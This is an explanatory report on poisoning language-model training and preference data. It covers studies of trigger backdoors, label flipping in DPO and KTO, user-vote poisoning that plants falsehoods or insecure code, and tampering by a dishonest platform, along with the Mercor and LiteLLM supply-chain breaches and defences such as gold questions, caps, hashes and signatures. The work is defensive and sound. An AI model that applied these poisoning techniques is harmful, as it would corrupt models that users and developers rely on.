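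At ten seconds each, a reviewer can read a random sample of 500 examples in a little under an hour and a half. If the sample comes from a dataset of 100,000 examples, 250 of them poisoned, the chance that it includes at least one poisoned example is 1 − 0.9975^500, or 71%. With 50 poisoned examples, the chance is only 22%. The fine-tuning experiments required a number closer to 50 than to 250, so the 250 case deliberately makes the reviewer's task easier.

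To catch a poisoned example, a reviewer has to recognise it as well as draw it. If q is the chance that a reviewer recognises one on reading it, the chance of catching at least one becomes about 1 − (1 − qk/N)^m. The table applies this formula to the same sample of 500.

| Poisoned examples in 100,000 | Reader recognises all | Reader recognises half | Reader recognises one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
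| 250 | 71% | 46% | 12% |
| 50 | 22% | 12% | 2% |

The realistic value of q depends on the kind of poison. It might be close to 1 for the poison Souly and colleagues used, because a harmful answer to a dangerous request stands out in a dataset meant to teach refusals, as does a German answer in an English dataset. It would probably be far lower for the correctly labelled examples in the 2023 experiments, since each one looks reasonable by itself. Reading more slowly might raise q, but a reviewer would get through fewer examples.

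A larger sample helps but takes longer to read. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of 50 poisoned examples, the reviewer would need to read about 6,000 examples, which would take roughly two working days at ten seconds each. If the reviewer recognises only half of the poisoned examples, the number doubles to about 12,000.

Spot checks also get weaker as datasets grow if attackers need roughly the same number of poisoned examples at any dataset size. Each clean example a developer adds then makes the poisoned ones harder to find without making the attack much less effective. A sample of 500 would work equally well on any dataset only if attackers had to poison a fixed percentage of it. In the cleaned Olmo 3 set of about 2.25 million examples, a sample of 500 would have a 5% chance of including one of 250 poisoned examples. Automated screens can examine every example, but they also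 make mistakes. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that survived 11 defences applied to the training data.

Reviewers are more likely to find poisoned examples if they choose whose contributions to read. Suppose all 50 poisoned examples came from one contributor who wrote 2,000 of the 100,000 examples in the dataset. Reading 100 of that contributor's examples gives a 92% chance of finding a poisoned one, while a random sample of the whole dataset would need about 5,000 examples for the same chance. The reviewer needs provenance records and a reason to suspect that contributor, such as a sudden burst of submissions.

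## Paid raters and public voters: OpenAI's contractors and the feedback button

Reading a suspected contributor's submissions helps less when that person only rates answers, because a single bad rating looks much like an honest mistake. Developers buy ratings from contractors and collect them from users through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath a chatbot's replies.

### How a choice changes the model

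Developers usually assume that every answer has a hidden score and that people tend to prefer the answer with the higher one. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, set out the standard formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Only the gap between the scores matters. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that is one point ahead wins 73% of the time, and one that is three points ahead wins 95%.

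The older way to use this formula starts with a reward model, a separate model that can score any answer. The developer trains it until the formula assigns high probabilities to the choices people made. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its original behaviour. A wrong rating can affect more than the pair of answers it belongs to, because the reward model learns from it and then scores answers that no person has seen.

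Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. It takes the score from the language model itself:

r(answer) = β × log(probability of the answer under the new model ÷ its probability under the original model)

Training can raise an answer's score only by making the model more likely to write that answer. The constant β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour, and Pathmanathan and colleagues found that lower values made poisoning easier. A related method, KTO, learns from single approving or disapproving votes instead of pairs of answers, so it suits a feedback button.

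With a reward model or with DPO, a wrong label can move the scores more than a right one. In the earlier question about installing a phone update, suppose the sensible answer is already one point ahead, which the formula converts to a 73% chance of winning. Training adjusts the scores in proportion to the remaining 27% after a vote for the sensible answer, but in proportion to 73% after a vote for the bad one, so the wrong vote causes an adjustment 2.7 times as large.

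Pathmanathan and colleagues exploited this effect in a dataset of 42,537 preference records. They added a trigger to some of the prompts and swapped the labels on those records, so that the model would learn to prefer harmful answers whenever the trigger appeared. GPT-4 then rated the harmfulness of the model's answers from 1 to 5. When the researchers poisoned a random 4% of the records, the average rating for one Llama 2 model was 3.43. They got almost the same rating, 3.42, by poisoning only 0.5%, or about 212 records, choosing those in which a cleanly trained model was most confident of the right answer. Choosing records this way requires the dataset and a model trained on it, which a dishonest engineer might have but a rater who sees one task at a time does not.

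Poisoning was much harder without a trigger. Swapping a carefully chosen 25% of the labels had about the same effect as swapping a random 50%. A rater who prefers bad answers on every subject would probably have to supply a large part of the dataset to do much damage.

Much of the earlier research on preference data measured poison as a percentage of the data. *POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) poisoned 3% of one dataset so that models would mention a chosen company or political subject when a trigger appeared, and 5% of another to make answers worse in one respect, such as truthfulness. Results of the first test varied widely across the 22 models. Averaged over four subjects, the poison raised the rate of mentions by less than one percentage point in Yi-1.5-9B and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14B. Model size did not predict the increase, which was 67 points in the 7-billion-parameter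 version of Llama 2 and 12 points in the 13-billion one.

Fu and colleagues also found that the effect grew log-linearly with the poisoned share of the data. Like the 2023 instruction-tuning results, this finding cannot show whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters. They also note that a model's owner usually lacks a full record of how its preference data came about.

### OpenAI's contractors and the ban on AI

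Much commercial preference data comes from people whose work outsiders rarely see. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI, then rate and critique the chatbot's replies. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, each contractor summarises what the user wanted and scores several versions of the reply from one to seven. If one reply scores six and another scores three, a developer can create a preference record that marks the first as better.

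The contractors mark replies down for flattery, too many emojis and claims of human experience. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* adds that they do not check facts beyond flagging obvious mistakes, and that one of them complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. A rater could therefore favour replies that contain a subtle falsehood without breaking any rule. Honest raters who interpret the guidelines differently will also disagree with each other, which makes a dishonest rater somewhat harder to detect.

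Eight days later, Cox published a second report, on how OpenAI's suppliers police this kind of work. Contractors may not use AI for it, and those who review other people's work may not use AI even to correct their grammar or translate a comment. Reviewers look for repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots and tasks finished unusually fast. Their written instructions are to judge the overall pattern rather than one clue, and not to tell a contractor what raised the suspicion, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

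The instructions also forbid AI detectors such as GPTZero, on the grounds that they are unreliable. On a project with 10,000 contractors, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of honest submissions would flag about 100 honest people each time everyone submitted one piece of work. Pasting a real user's conversation into an outside website would also disclose it to another company, although Cox quotes only the concern about reliability.

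Two of the three OpenAI contractors Cox interviewed said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One called it "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Another contractor shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Cox's sources are anonymous, and OpenAI gave no detailed reply in the report, as International Business Times points out. But Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors, confirmed that its contracts prohibit language models and that it removes anyone it catches using them.

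Raters' use of AI is mainly a quality problem, but it also makes provenance records wrong. Raters who consult the same chatbot may repeat its mistakes, and then their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

Cox does not say that the contractor who deliberately chose the worst answers worked on OpenAI's projects. The contractor doubted that the sabotage made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating the same kind of material. The experiments without a trigger suggest that the contractor was probably right. A rater who chose bad answers only on one narrow subject might have more influence.

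### What the checks could catch

The checks Cox describes suit contractors who write text, but even there they have limits. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* relays interviews from New Scientist in which a worker called Alice said that only the most careless people get caught using AI, because anyone can tell a chatbot to avoid the usual signs of AI writing. Another worker, Bob, used AI against the rules and was later promoted to a job catching others who did the same. His employer's software took screenshots of workers' screens at random, and he could sometimes see ChatGPT open in another tab.

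Ratings leave fewer signs. A rater who clicks at random may finish suspiciously fast, but one who wants to pick the worst reply has to read them all first and may take as long as an honest rater. The written critiques on Project Lily might expose a saboteur, who would have to justify bad choices, though a plausible excuse is easy to invent. To detect deliberately bad choices, a supplier has to compare each rater's choices with known answers or with other raters' choices. OpenAI's suppliers may do this, but the checks in Cox's report are aimed at AI use.

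Scale AI, another supplier of training data, apparently struggled with cruder cheating. In *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, Landymore relays an Inc. magazine investigation into a programme that produced data for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. Internal documents described contributors submitting gibberish, false information and chatbot output. A former manager said that nobody checked backgrounds or degrees, and that the company once assigned 800 spammers to the manager's team. Supervisors were advised to use ZeroGPT, an AI detector. Some people Scale removed came back by using a VPN, which hides a user's location.

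Scale disputed the story and said it had removed spam before delivering anything to customers. The episode is better evidence of weak control over who could contribute than of damage to Google's models. Unreported AI use was also already known by then. Equity Mates' *The people paid to train AI are outsourcing their work to AI* reports an early estimate that AI had done 33 to 46% of the work in one study of crowd workers.

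A lab that changes suppliers may still get the same raters. Fortune's *OpenAI Is Phasing Out Scale AI Work Following Startup’s Meta Deal* (2025) reports that OpenAI was moving work from Scale to newer firms such as Mercor by June 2025. Google buys ratings from several firms, including Accenture, according to a Guardian report copied in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). Unless these firms share information, a person banned by one could sign up with another.

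### One user's votes

Contractors at least sign an agreement, but users usually need only an account to press thumbs-up. Many developers have regarded this feedback as low-risk, partly because each vote is one of many and users cannot write the model's replies. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one ordinary user could still change a model for everyone.

Their simulated attacker could write prompts and vote on replies, but could not edit them. The prompts led the model to state a chosen falsehood some of the time, and the attacker upvoted those replies and downvoted the correct ones. The researchers mixed 200 such examples with 1,800 ordinary ones and used KTO to train Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on the mixture. They then tested it on normal questions without the manipulative instructions.

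One falsehood was that an invented animal exists. Given a true and a false statement about it, the original model chose the false one 5% of the time. After training, that rose to 51%, or 65% with a stronger version of the attack. The model's score on a general-knowledge test stayed at about 60%, so the developer would not have detected the attack from that test.

The team also planted false financial news. The original model already chose the false headline 34% of the time, and the attack raised this to 81%. With only 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the figure was still 73%. The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, as Souly and colleagues had found for other kinds of training data. In a third test, the attack made the model write code with a known security flaw in 60% of open-ended programming tasks.

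The false claims were much less persistent when the model had to answer in its own words. When asked an open question about the animal or the financial news, it went back to its earlier answers, even after training on 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, 16% of its answers were false. Most people don't use a chatbot to choose between two statements, so the 51% and 65% figures overstate what a typical user would notice. The programming result is more worrying because it came from open-ended tasks.

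The training method also made a large difference. When Hillel and colleagues used DPO instead of KTO, they reported 11% for the two-option test and 5% for open questions. They describe the effect as comparable to KTO's, but 11% is much closer to the original 5% than to KTO's 51%. A developer that trains with DPO is less vulnerable to this attack, although Pathmanathan and colleagues showed that DPO can be very sensitive to well-chosen swapped labels.

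Hillel and colleagues assembled the feedback themselves rather than submitting it to a live service, and they acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not test. The attack also works only if the developer accepts all of one person's votes. At one vote a minute, that person could cast 200 in less than three and a half hours.

To detect such an attack, a developer could look for accounts that cast many votes on one narrow subject and for prompts containing a false claim that the model then repeats. Counting only a few votes per account would weaken the attack, as would discarding votes on replies that mostly copy the prompt. Both defences follow from how the attack works, but Hillel and colleagues did not test them.

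### Gold questions and overlapping ratings

Contractors can do more damage than one voter because a supplier expects them to submit hundreds or thousands of ratings. Gold questions are the simplest way to check those ratings. Suppose a supplier has 10,000 raters who choose between two answers. It hides 20 gold questions among each person's tasks and requires 16 correct answers. If p is the chance of getting one question right, then

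P(pass) = the sum, for i from 16 to 20, of C(20, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(20 − i)

where C(20, i) is the number of ways to pick i questions out of 20. The table gives the results for four kinds of rater.

| Rater | Chance of getting each gold question right | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 50% | 0.6% |
| Honest, with clear guidelines | 90% | 95.7% |
| Honest, with contradictory guidelines | 80% | 63% |
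| Cheats only on a topic that makes up 1% of tasks, otherwise 90% accurate | 89% | 94% |

The test removes nearly everyone who clicks at random, but it also fails 4.3% of honest raters. If 100 of the 10,000 people choose at random, about 99 of them fail, together with roughly 430 honest raters, so four out of five people who fail have done nothing wrong. If everyone who failed got a second set of 20 questions before any dismissal, about 18 honest raters and about 99 random ones would fail both times.

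If poor guidelines lower an honest rater's accuracy to 80%, that rater's chance of failing the test rises to 37%. A supplier with guidelines like those described on Project Lily should fix them before using gold questions to dismiss anyone.

Gold questions are unlikely to catch a rater who cheats on only one topic. If 1% of questions concern that topic, there is an 82% chance (0.99^20) that none of the 20 gold questions does. Even when one does, a single wrong answer seldom causes a fail. The supplier would need about 300 gold questions per person for a 95% chance of including at least one on that topic. It would do better to write extra gold questions on subjects where a planted preference could do serious harm, such as medicines or computer security. It also has to replace gold questions regularly, because raters may learn to recognise them and answer only those honestly.

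Overlapping ratings, in which several people judge the same pair, don't require known answers. A saboteur who rates a pair alone can always get the worse answer accepted. If two honest raters, each 90% accurate, also judge the pair and the majority decides, the saboteur succeeds only when at least one of them makes a mistake, which happens 19% of the time.

The comparison also helps to identify the saboteur. Two honest raters with 90% accuracy disagree on 18 pairs out of 100, while a rater who always picks the worse answer disagrees with an honest one on 90. Someone who cheats only on one topic that makes up 1% of tasks would disagree on fewer than 19, which is too close to 18 to notice. But if the supplier sorts 1,000 shared tasks by topic, that person will disagree with an honest rater on about nine of the ten tasks on that topic, compared with about two for another honest rater.

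Giving each task to three people triples the cost of labour, and it relies on them making their mistakes independently. Two accounts controlled by one person can outvote an honest rater if they receive the same task, so the supplier should assign tasks at random. Overlap also helps less with written answers, because three honest people will write three different replies.

### Caps, identity checks and separate roles

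Capping the number of examples each account can contribute limits the damage when other checks miss something. With a cap of 20, an attacker needs 13 accounts to add 250 bad examples, but only three to add 50, which is closer to what some of the fine-tuning experiments required. The cap depends on the supplier checking who is behind each account, because otherwise one person can open 13 in an afternoon.

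Such a low cap would also be unworkable for most paid projects. A dataset of 100,000 examples would need 5,000 contractors, each of whom would soon run out of work. A cap on each subject is more practical. For example, a contractor could rate thousands of pairs in total, but no more than 20 about any one company, medicine or software tool. A low overall cap would work for users' votes. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, according to Cox, so OpenAI could count at most 20 votes from each and still have far more than it could use.

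A supplier of paid contractors can verify an identity document at sign-up and check whether several accounts share a bank account. These checks would have made it harder for banned spammers to return to Scale's projects through a VPN. A chatbot company usually knows less about its users. It could require a verified phone number or ignore votes from new accounts, but an attacker can buy phone numbers and old accounts. The company should therefore trust users' votes less than ratings from identified contractors.

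New contractors can start on probation. The supplier quarantines their first few hundred ratings and releases them for training only after comparing a sample with gold answers or other people's choices. Probation discourages spammers who want quick money, since they have to do a lot of work before anyone accepts it. A patient attacker can behave well at first and cheat later, so the supplier has to keep testing after probation ends.

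Least access means giving people only the files and permissions they need for their current task. A rater needs to see one task and submit one choice, but doesn't need to edit older ratings or see who else rated the same pair. Scale seems to have neglected this principle with its own contractor records. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* cites a Business Insider report that the company kept them in public Google Docs, some of which anyone with the link could edit. Some spreadsheets labelled workers as "cheating". If one of those was editable, a labelled worker with the link could have removed the label or moved it to someone else.

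Different people should write an example, rate it and approve the batch, so that a bad example has to get past three people. None of them should be able to choose whose work they receive. The approvers need checks too, because an attacker could seek promotion to that role. Bob had broken the AI rule himself before his employer put him in charge of enforcing it. A supplier can hide gold questions among approvers' tasks, as it does among raters'.

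The feedback button gives the same user two of these roles, writing the prompt and judging the reply, and the attack by Hillel and colleagues depends on that combination. A developer could separate them by using votes only to select conversations, then asking contractors to rate the replies. One user's votes could still influence which conversations the contractors see, but would no longer decide which answer the model learns to prefer.

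### Costs to contributors

Separating the roles exposes private conversations to more strangers, and if three people rate the same conversation, three read it instead of one. Project Lily's contractors do not see usernames, but IBTimes Australia reports that they see a summary of the user's past chats, which sometimes includes the user's location. OpenAI filters out names, addresses and similar details but acknowledges that some identifying information gets through. A developer can reduce the exposure by leaving out the summary and having several people rate the same conversation only on subjects where tampering would do the most harm.

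The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT* reports that Anthropic strips account identifiers such as email addresses from conversations before people review them. This protects users, but a developer that deletes every link to the account can no longer count one person's votes or remove them after an attack. The developer can avoid this by replacing the account name with a random code and storing the key separately, where raters and data engineers cannot read it.

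Contractors face closer surveillance. Random screenshots may catch someone using a chatbot, but they may also capture private messages or medical information on a home computer. Suppliers have also excluded whole countries. Landymore reports that Scale's guidelines called for rejecting or removing contributors from countries including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. This rule punishes honest people, and contributors can evade it with a VPN.

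Honest contractors may also lose work without learning why, since OpenAI's reviewers must not reveal what made them suspicious. There are good reasons for this secrecy, but mistakes happen. TechRepublic reported that Scale's exposed files named people it had "mistakenly banned". A second reviewer with access to the evidence could decide appeals without revealing the gold questions or the warning signs.

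Insecure work may lower the quality of the data. Alice told New Scientist that companies wanting good data should offer good contracts, and complained of low pay and projects that end without warning. Another worker, Carol, began using a chatbot to check that she was following the guidelines because she was terrified of losing her income. Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* relays a Wired report that GlobalLogic, which employed raters of Google's AI, seemed to be using their ratings to train an automated replacement.

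None of this is evidence that badly treated contractors commonly sabotage models. Higher pay doesn't guarantee careful work, and Project Lily reportedly pays more than $50 an hour for a job one contractor described as "very rote". But clear guidelines, realistic time limits and notice before a project ends would give people fewer reasons to take shortcuts. They would also make the checks more accurate, because fewer honest people would look like cheats.

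Identity checks can harm contractors long after a project ends, because a supplier that keeps passport scans and bank details for thousands of people gives thieves another reason to break in. The supplier can limit the damage by deleting each scan once it has verified the person and keeping only a record of the result.

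## The Mercor breach: when the data supplier is compromised

Someone who breaks into a data supplier may be able to change every rater's ratings, whereas a dishonest rater can change only their own. In March 2026 attackers broke into Mercor, which recruits specialists in fields such as medicine, law and literature to produce training data. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). Mercor hired about 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Kommersant's *ИИ-компанию Mercor обвинили в раскрытии персональных данных работников партнерам*, citing The Wall Street Journal.

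### From a security scanner to Mercor

The attack reached Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects software to many companies' AI models. LiteLLM's developers used an outside scanner, Trivy, to check their code for security flaws. They had not specified which version of Trivy to run, so when attackers compromised Trivy, LiteLLM's systems apparently ran the compromised version. *Security Townhall Updates*, by two LiteLLM executives (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), explains that the scanner shared an environment with the release tools and could read the long-lived passwords for publishing new versions.

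On 24 March the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes code that searched a computer for cloud keys, database passwords and similar secrets and sent them to the attackers. PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes. That was long enough to reach many companies, because developers download LiteLLM more than 95 million times a month, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*. At that rate, they would have downloaded it about 88,000 times in 40 minutes, though some of those downloads would have been of older, safe versions.

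According to TechInformed, Mercor disclosed on 31 March, in a post on X and comments to TechCrunch, that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) calls Mercor the first organisation to acknowledge publicly that the attack had led to a breach. Mercor said it had contained the incident and brought in outside forensic experts, but confirmed little else.

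The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes of data. BeyondMachines' *Mercor AI Startup Hit by Supply Chain Attack via LiteLLM Compromise* lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and three terabytes of storage containing video interviews and identity documents. The group posted samples that appeared to include Slack messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples suggest Lapsus$ had at least some of Mercor's data but do not confirm the full list. Mint, citing TechCrunch, reports that Mercor's spokesperson did not comment on whether anyone had accessed or misused customers' and contractors' data.

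It is also unclear who broke in. Security researchers attribute the malicious LiteLLM code to another group, TeamPCP, which they think had recently begun working with Lapsus$. According to GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill*, the evidence on the Mercor theft points to TeamPCP, although the claims were made under the Lapsus$ name.

In early April, Wired reported, citing unnamed people, that Meta had paused all work with Mercor indefinitely. A Meta spokesperson later confirmed the pause to The Wall Street Journal, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Benzinga reports that OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its proprietary datasets, and that OpenAI said the breach had not affected user data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk*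 (2026) reports that Anthropic was also investigating.

By 23 April, Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits alleging that the breach exposed contractors' interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots of their computers. The plaintiffs also make accusations that don't depend on the breach, for example that Mercor trained customers' models on material that other companies may own. Mercor said it would contest these "speculative claims" in court.

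In August the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in the LiteLLM attack and linked the archive to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). This fits Mercor's description of itself as one of thousands of victims.

### Could the intruders have changed the data?

None of these reports describes altered training data, but that is weak evidence that the data is intact. None of them gives the results of Mercor's forensic investigation, and investigators looking for stolen files might not compare training examples with the originals. Nolan mentions unconfirmed talk that customers' datasets "may have been compromised", which could mean that someone copied them, changed them or both.

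The intruders could have changed data only if the keys they stole gave them write access. Some cloud keys only let their holder read files, which is enough to copy a database, so even a full list of the stolen files would not prove that the intruders could edit ratings.

The attackers who published malicious versions of LiteLLM could clearly tamper with a product, but they had less obvious reason to tamper with training data. An extortion group makes money by threatening to publish stolen data, and it would earn nothing by secretly altering preference records unless somebody wanted the trained model to misbehave. Tampering was therefore probably much less likely than theft, but that is a guess about motives, and a customer would need better evidence before using the data.

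The theft could also make later tampering easier. If the stolen files included gold questions or reviewers' instructions, a dishonest contractor who obtained them could learn how to pass the checks. Stolen identity documents could help an attacker sign up under another person's name. After such a breach, a supplier should replace its gold questions and verify its contractors again, even if every existing rating is intact.

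### What a party in the middle can do

Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, tested what a dishonest company could do to preference data after the raters had finished. Their attacker is not a labelling firm but the company running the platform where a customer trains its model. Either company can hold all the ratings before training starts.

In the experiment, the customer wants its model to produce less hate speech. The platform automatically picks out records that involve hate speech and swaps the labels on some or all of them. It doesn't change the prompts, the answers, or the labels on other subjects.

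The dataset contained 6,192 preference records, about a quarter of them involving hate speech. The researchers used it to train two small reward models, DistilBERT and GPT-2 small, and measured how accurately each predicted the human choices in a test set.

| Hate-speech records with swapped labels | DistilBERT accuracy | GPT-2 small accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| 25% | 63.7% | 65.6% |
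| 50% | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| 75% | 59.9% | 63.0% |
| 100% | 59.1% | 63.4% |

Swapping half of the hate-speech labels, or about 770 records, lowered the accuracy of GPT-2 small by less than one percentage point. A customer who checked only overall accuracy could easily miss so small a drop. But the poisoned reward models tended to score texts related to hate speech higher than the clean models did.

Entezami and Naseh then used the reward models to train three language models with 117 to 762 million parameters, and scored these models' answers with a clean reward model. The scores generally fell, though the pattern varied between models. The shift was noticeable even when the platform had swapped only 25% of the hate-speech labels, about 6% of the whole dataset.

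The experiment is a better guide to what an attacker could try than to how much damage an attack would do to a commercial model. The language models were tiny by current standards, and no people judged their answers. Even the clean reward models were right only about two-thirds of the time, compared with half for guessing.

Changes made through a compromised platform would also get past many of the checks on individual raters, because they happen after the raters have finished. If three people rated the same pair, an intruder with write access could change all three choices. A customer can still detect this by hiding its own gold questions among the tasks and checking the answers in the delivered file. With 20 gold questions on one topic and raters who are 90% accurate, it should find about 18 correct answers, but only about two if someone has swapped every label on that topic. If the supplier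 knows which questions are gold, an intruder could find out too and leave those labels alone.

### Hashes, manifests and signatures

Gold questions reveal widespread changes, but an intruder who swaps 50 labels could miss every gold question. Hashes can reveal a single changed label, even when the file's size and record count stay the same. The supplier should hash each file as soon as its ratings pass their last quality check, and store the hash where the staff and software that prepare deliveries cannot edit it.

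The hashes then go into the manifest, along with the customer's name, the date and the number of records. A manifest alone is not enough, because an intruder who can replace a file may also be able to replace the manifest.

The supplier therefore signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number it never shares. The customer checks the signature with a matching public key. Without the private key, an intruder cannot create a valid signature for an altered manifest. But the customer must get the public key separately, before any delivery, or the intruder could supply a fake one with the altered files. When LiteLLM began signing its container images this way after the March attack, it recommended taking its public key from a fixed point in the project's history that nobody could edit unnoticed. In November it switched to a signing method that does not rely on a stored key.

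The private key also has to stay out of the delivery system. In March, LiteLLM's scanner could read the publishing passwords because they were in the same environment, and it could have read a signing key there too. A supplier can keep the key in a separate service or a hardware device that signs manifests without revealing it.

When a delivery arrives, the customer should check the signature, recompute every hash and look for missing or extra files. It should then compare the contents with the original work. LiteLLM made a similar comparison after the March attack, checking 20 earlier PyPI releases against the source code they were supposed to be built from. ITPro reports that the security firm Endor Labs found code in the malicious versions that was not in the public source, so the same comparison would have exposed them.

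For training data, the originals are the choices and text that raters submitted. The supplier should keep a copy that the people who prepare deliveries cannot change. If the supplier does not want to identify its raters, it can replace their names with random codes or let an independent auditor compare the delivered data with the originals.

After these checks, the customer should save its own copy of the data and set its training software to fetch files by hash. A training script that fetches the "latest" version will load whatever is there that day. LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected by the March attack because its developers had specified exact versions of its components.

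### Limiting what an intruder can reach

Short-lived credentials give thieves less time to act. If an export program receives a password that expires after 15 minutes, someone who steals it cannot use it the next day. The program should be able to read finished files but not edit them. An intruder who takes over the system that issues passwords could still request new ones, so the supplier also has to protect that system and record each request.

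Giving each customer a separate workspace limits how far an intruder can go. A supplier working for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta can give each its own storage, keys and staff permissions, so a password stolen from one project does not open the others. Dholakia and Jaff describe a similar change at LiteLLM, which decided to run its tests, security scans and releases in separate environments. Separation costs more and makes it harder to move staff between projects, but fewer customers have to check their data after a breach.

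### A valid signature on a malicious release

LiteLLM had introduced signing and several other controls by October 2026, but attackers still published a malicious version. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the company's investigation. On 27 May someone put a file containing a master key into a public repository. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key. On 10 October an intruder used it to take over the GitHub access of the organisation's owner and then of two engineers.

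LiteLLM had allowed releases only from an account tied to one laptop in its office. That week it had relaxed the rule so that two engineers could release daily fixes, as IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports. On 21 October the intruder started a release with one stolen account and approved it with another. LiteLLM's own release pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version (LiteLLM, 2026). Users downloaded it from PyPI about 49,000 times.

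In the spring, LiteLLM (2026) had hoped that signed build records would make users confident that releases were "safe and from us". The October release came from LiteLLM's pipeline but was not safe. According to Help Net Security, the build record for its container image named the source as "Berri-AI" instead of "BerriAI", the real project. A program that checked for an exact match would have rejected the release, but a person could easily overlook the hyphen.

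A valid signature shows that someone with access to the key signed a particular file and that nobody has changed the file since. The signature will still be valid if an intruder swaps labels before the supplier computes the first hash, or if a rater deliberately chooses bad answers, so it cannot show that the data was trustworthy when signed.

The supplier can narrow this gap by having its signing service reject any file whose hash differs from the one recorded after the last quality check. Approving a delivery should also require a physical device, because the October attacker used two stolen accounts to pass a two-person approval. Exceptions to these rules need an expiry date and close monitoring.

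### What a security certificate proves

A customer may accept a security certificate instead of checking these details itself. Two common standards are ISO 27001, which covers how a company manages information security, and SOC 2 Type 2, in which an auditor reports whether the company's controls worked over a past period. After the March attack, LiteLLM (2026) announced that it was seeking recertification under both standards through Vanta, a compliance company, and hiring independent auditors to verify the results.

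If the company that prepares the evidence for an audit also controls the audit, a customer has little way of knowing whether anyone tested the evidence properly. The customer should ask for the auditor's full report, find out who carried out the tests, and check that the tests covered the systems that store and export training data.

Even a careful audit could easily have missed the weaknesses behind the October attack. An audit of earlier months could not have shown that LiteLLM would relax its approval rule in the week of the attack. Auditors who checked a sample of cancelled keys might also have missed the one the team forgot. Both standards concern security practices, so a supplier could meet them and still deliver preference records in which a rater had chosen the worse answers.

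### Notification and quarantine

A customer can hold back suspicious data only if it knows about the breach. Mercor disclosed the breach publicly a week after the malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared, although it may have told customers privately earlier. A contract can require the supplier to give notice within, say, 24 hours of suspecting a break-in, rather than after it finishes investigating. The contract should also require the supplier to preserve its logs, replace exposed keys and list every delivery that an intruder could have changed. The same duties should apply to subcontractors.

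The supplier should keep a copy of its logs outside the affected systems. According to LiteLLM's first statement about the October attack, the intruder used a third engineer's account to delete records of the release. The contract should also require the supplier to correct its explanation of an incident if it later proves wrong. LiteLLM initially suspected that the intruder had used a recently patched flaw, but later traced the attack to the key exposed in May.

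The change in explanation matters for quarantine because it changes the earliest date the intruder could have got in. If the same events had happened at a data supplier, a quarantine starting at the first known intrusion would cover the 11 days before the October release, while one starting when the key became public would cover 147 days. With weekly deliveries, that is about 21 deliveries instead of one or two. The customer should begin with the longer period and shorten it only if reliable logs rule out earlier access.

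For the Mercor breach, a reasonable start for the quarantine period is 24 March at 10:39 UTC, when the first malicious version of LiteLLM appeared, unless investigators find that the intruder got in earlier. The quarantine should end only after the supplier has removed the intruder, replaced the stolen keys and confirmed that its systems are clean. Pausing new work, as Meta did, would not by itself show whether data already received is safe to use.

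The date when someone could last have changed an example matters more than the date when a rater wrote it. If a contractor rated a pair of answers in January and the customer downloaded the file on 27 March, the file belongs in quarantine. A file downloaded and hashed on 20 March does not, as long as the customer's copy still matches that hash.

The customer can release a quarantined file if it matches a manifest signed before the exposed period. Otherwise, the customer can compare the file with the raters' original submissions or an older backup. If neither exists, it can pay new raters to judge a sample of the file, preferably from subjects where tampering would do the most harm.

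Sorting the sample by subject helps here too. If someone had swapped a quarter of the hate-speech labels in Entezami and Naseh's dataset, a new rater would disagree with about 22% of all the delivered labels, compared with 18% if the original raters were honest and 90% accurate. In a sample of 200, that difference could be mistaken for chance. Among the hate-speech records, the disagreement would be about 34%, which is hard to explain by ordinary mistakes.

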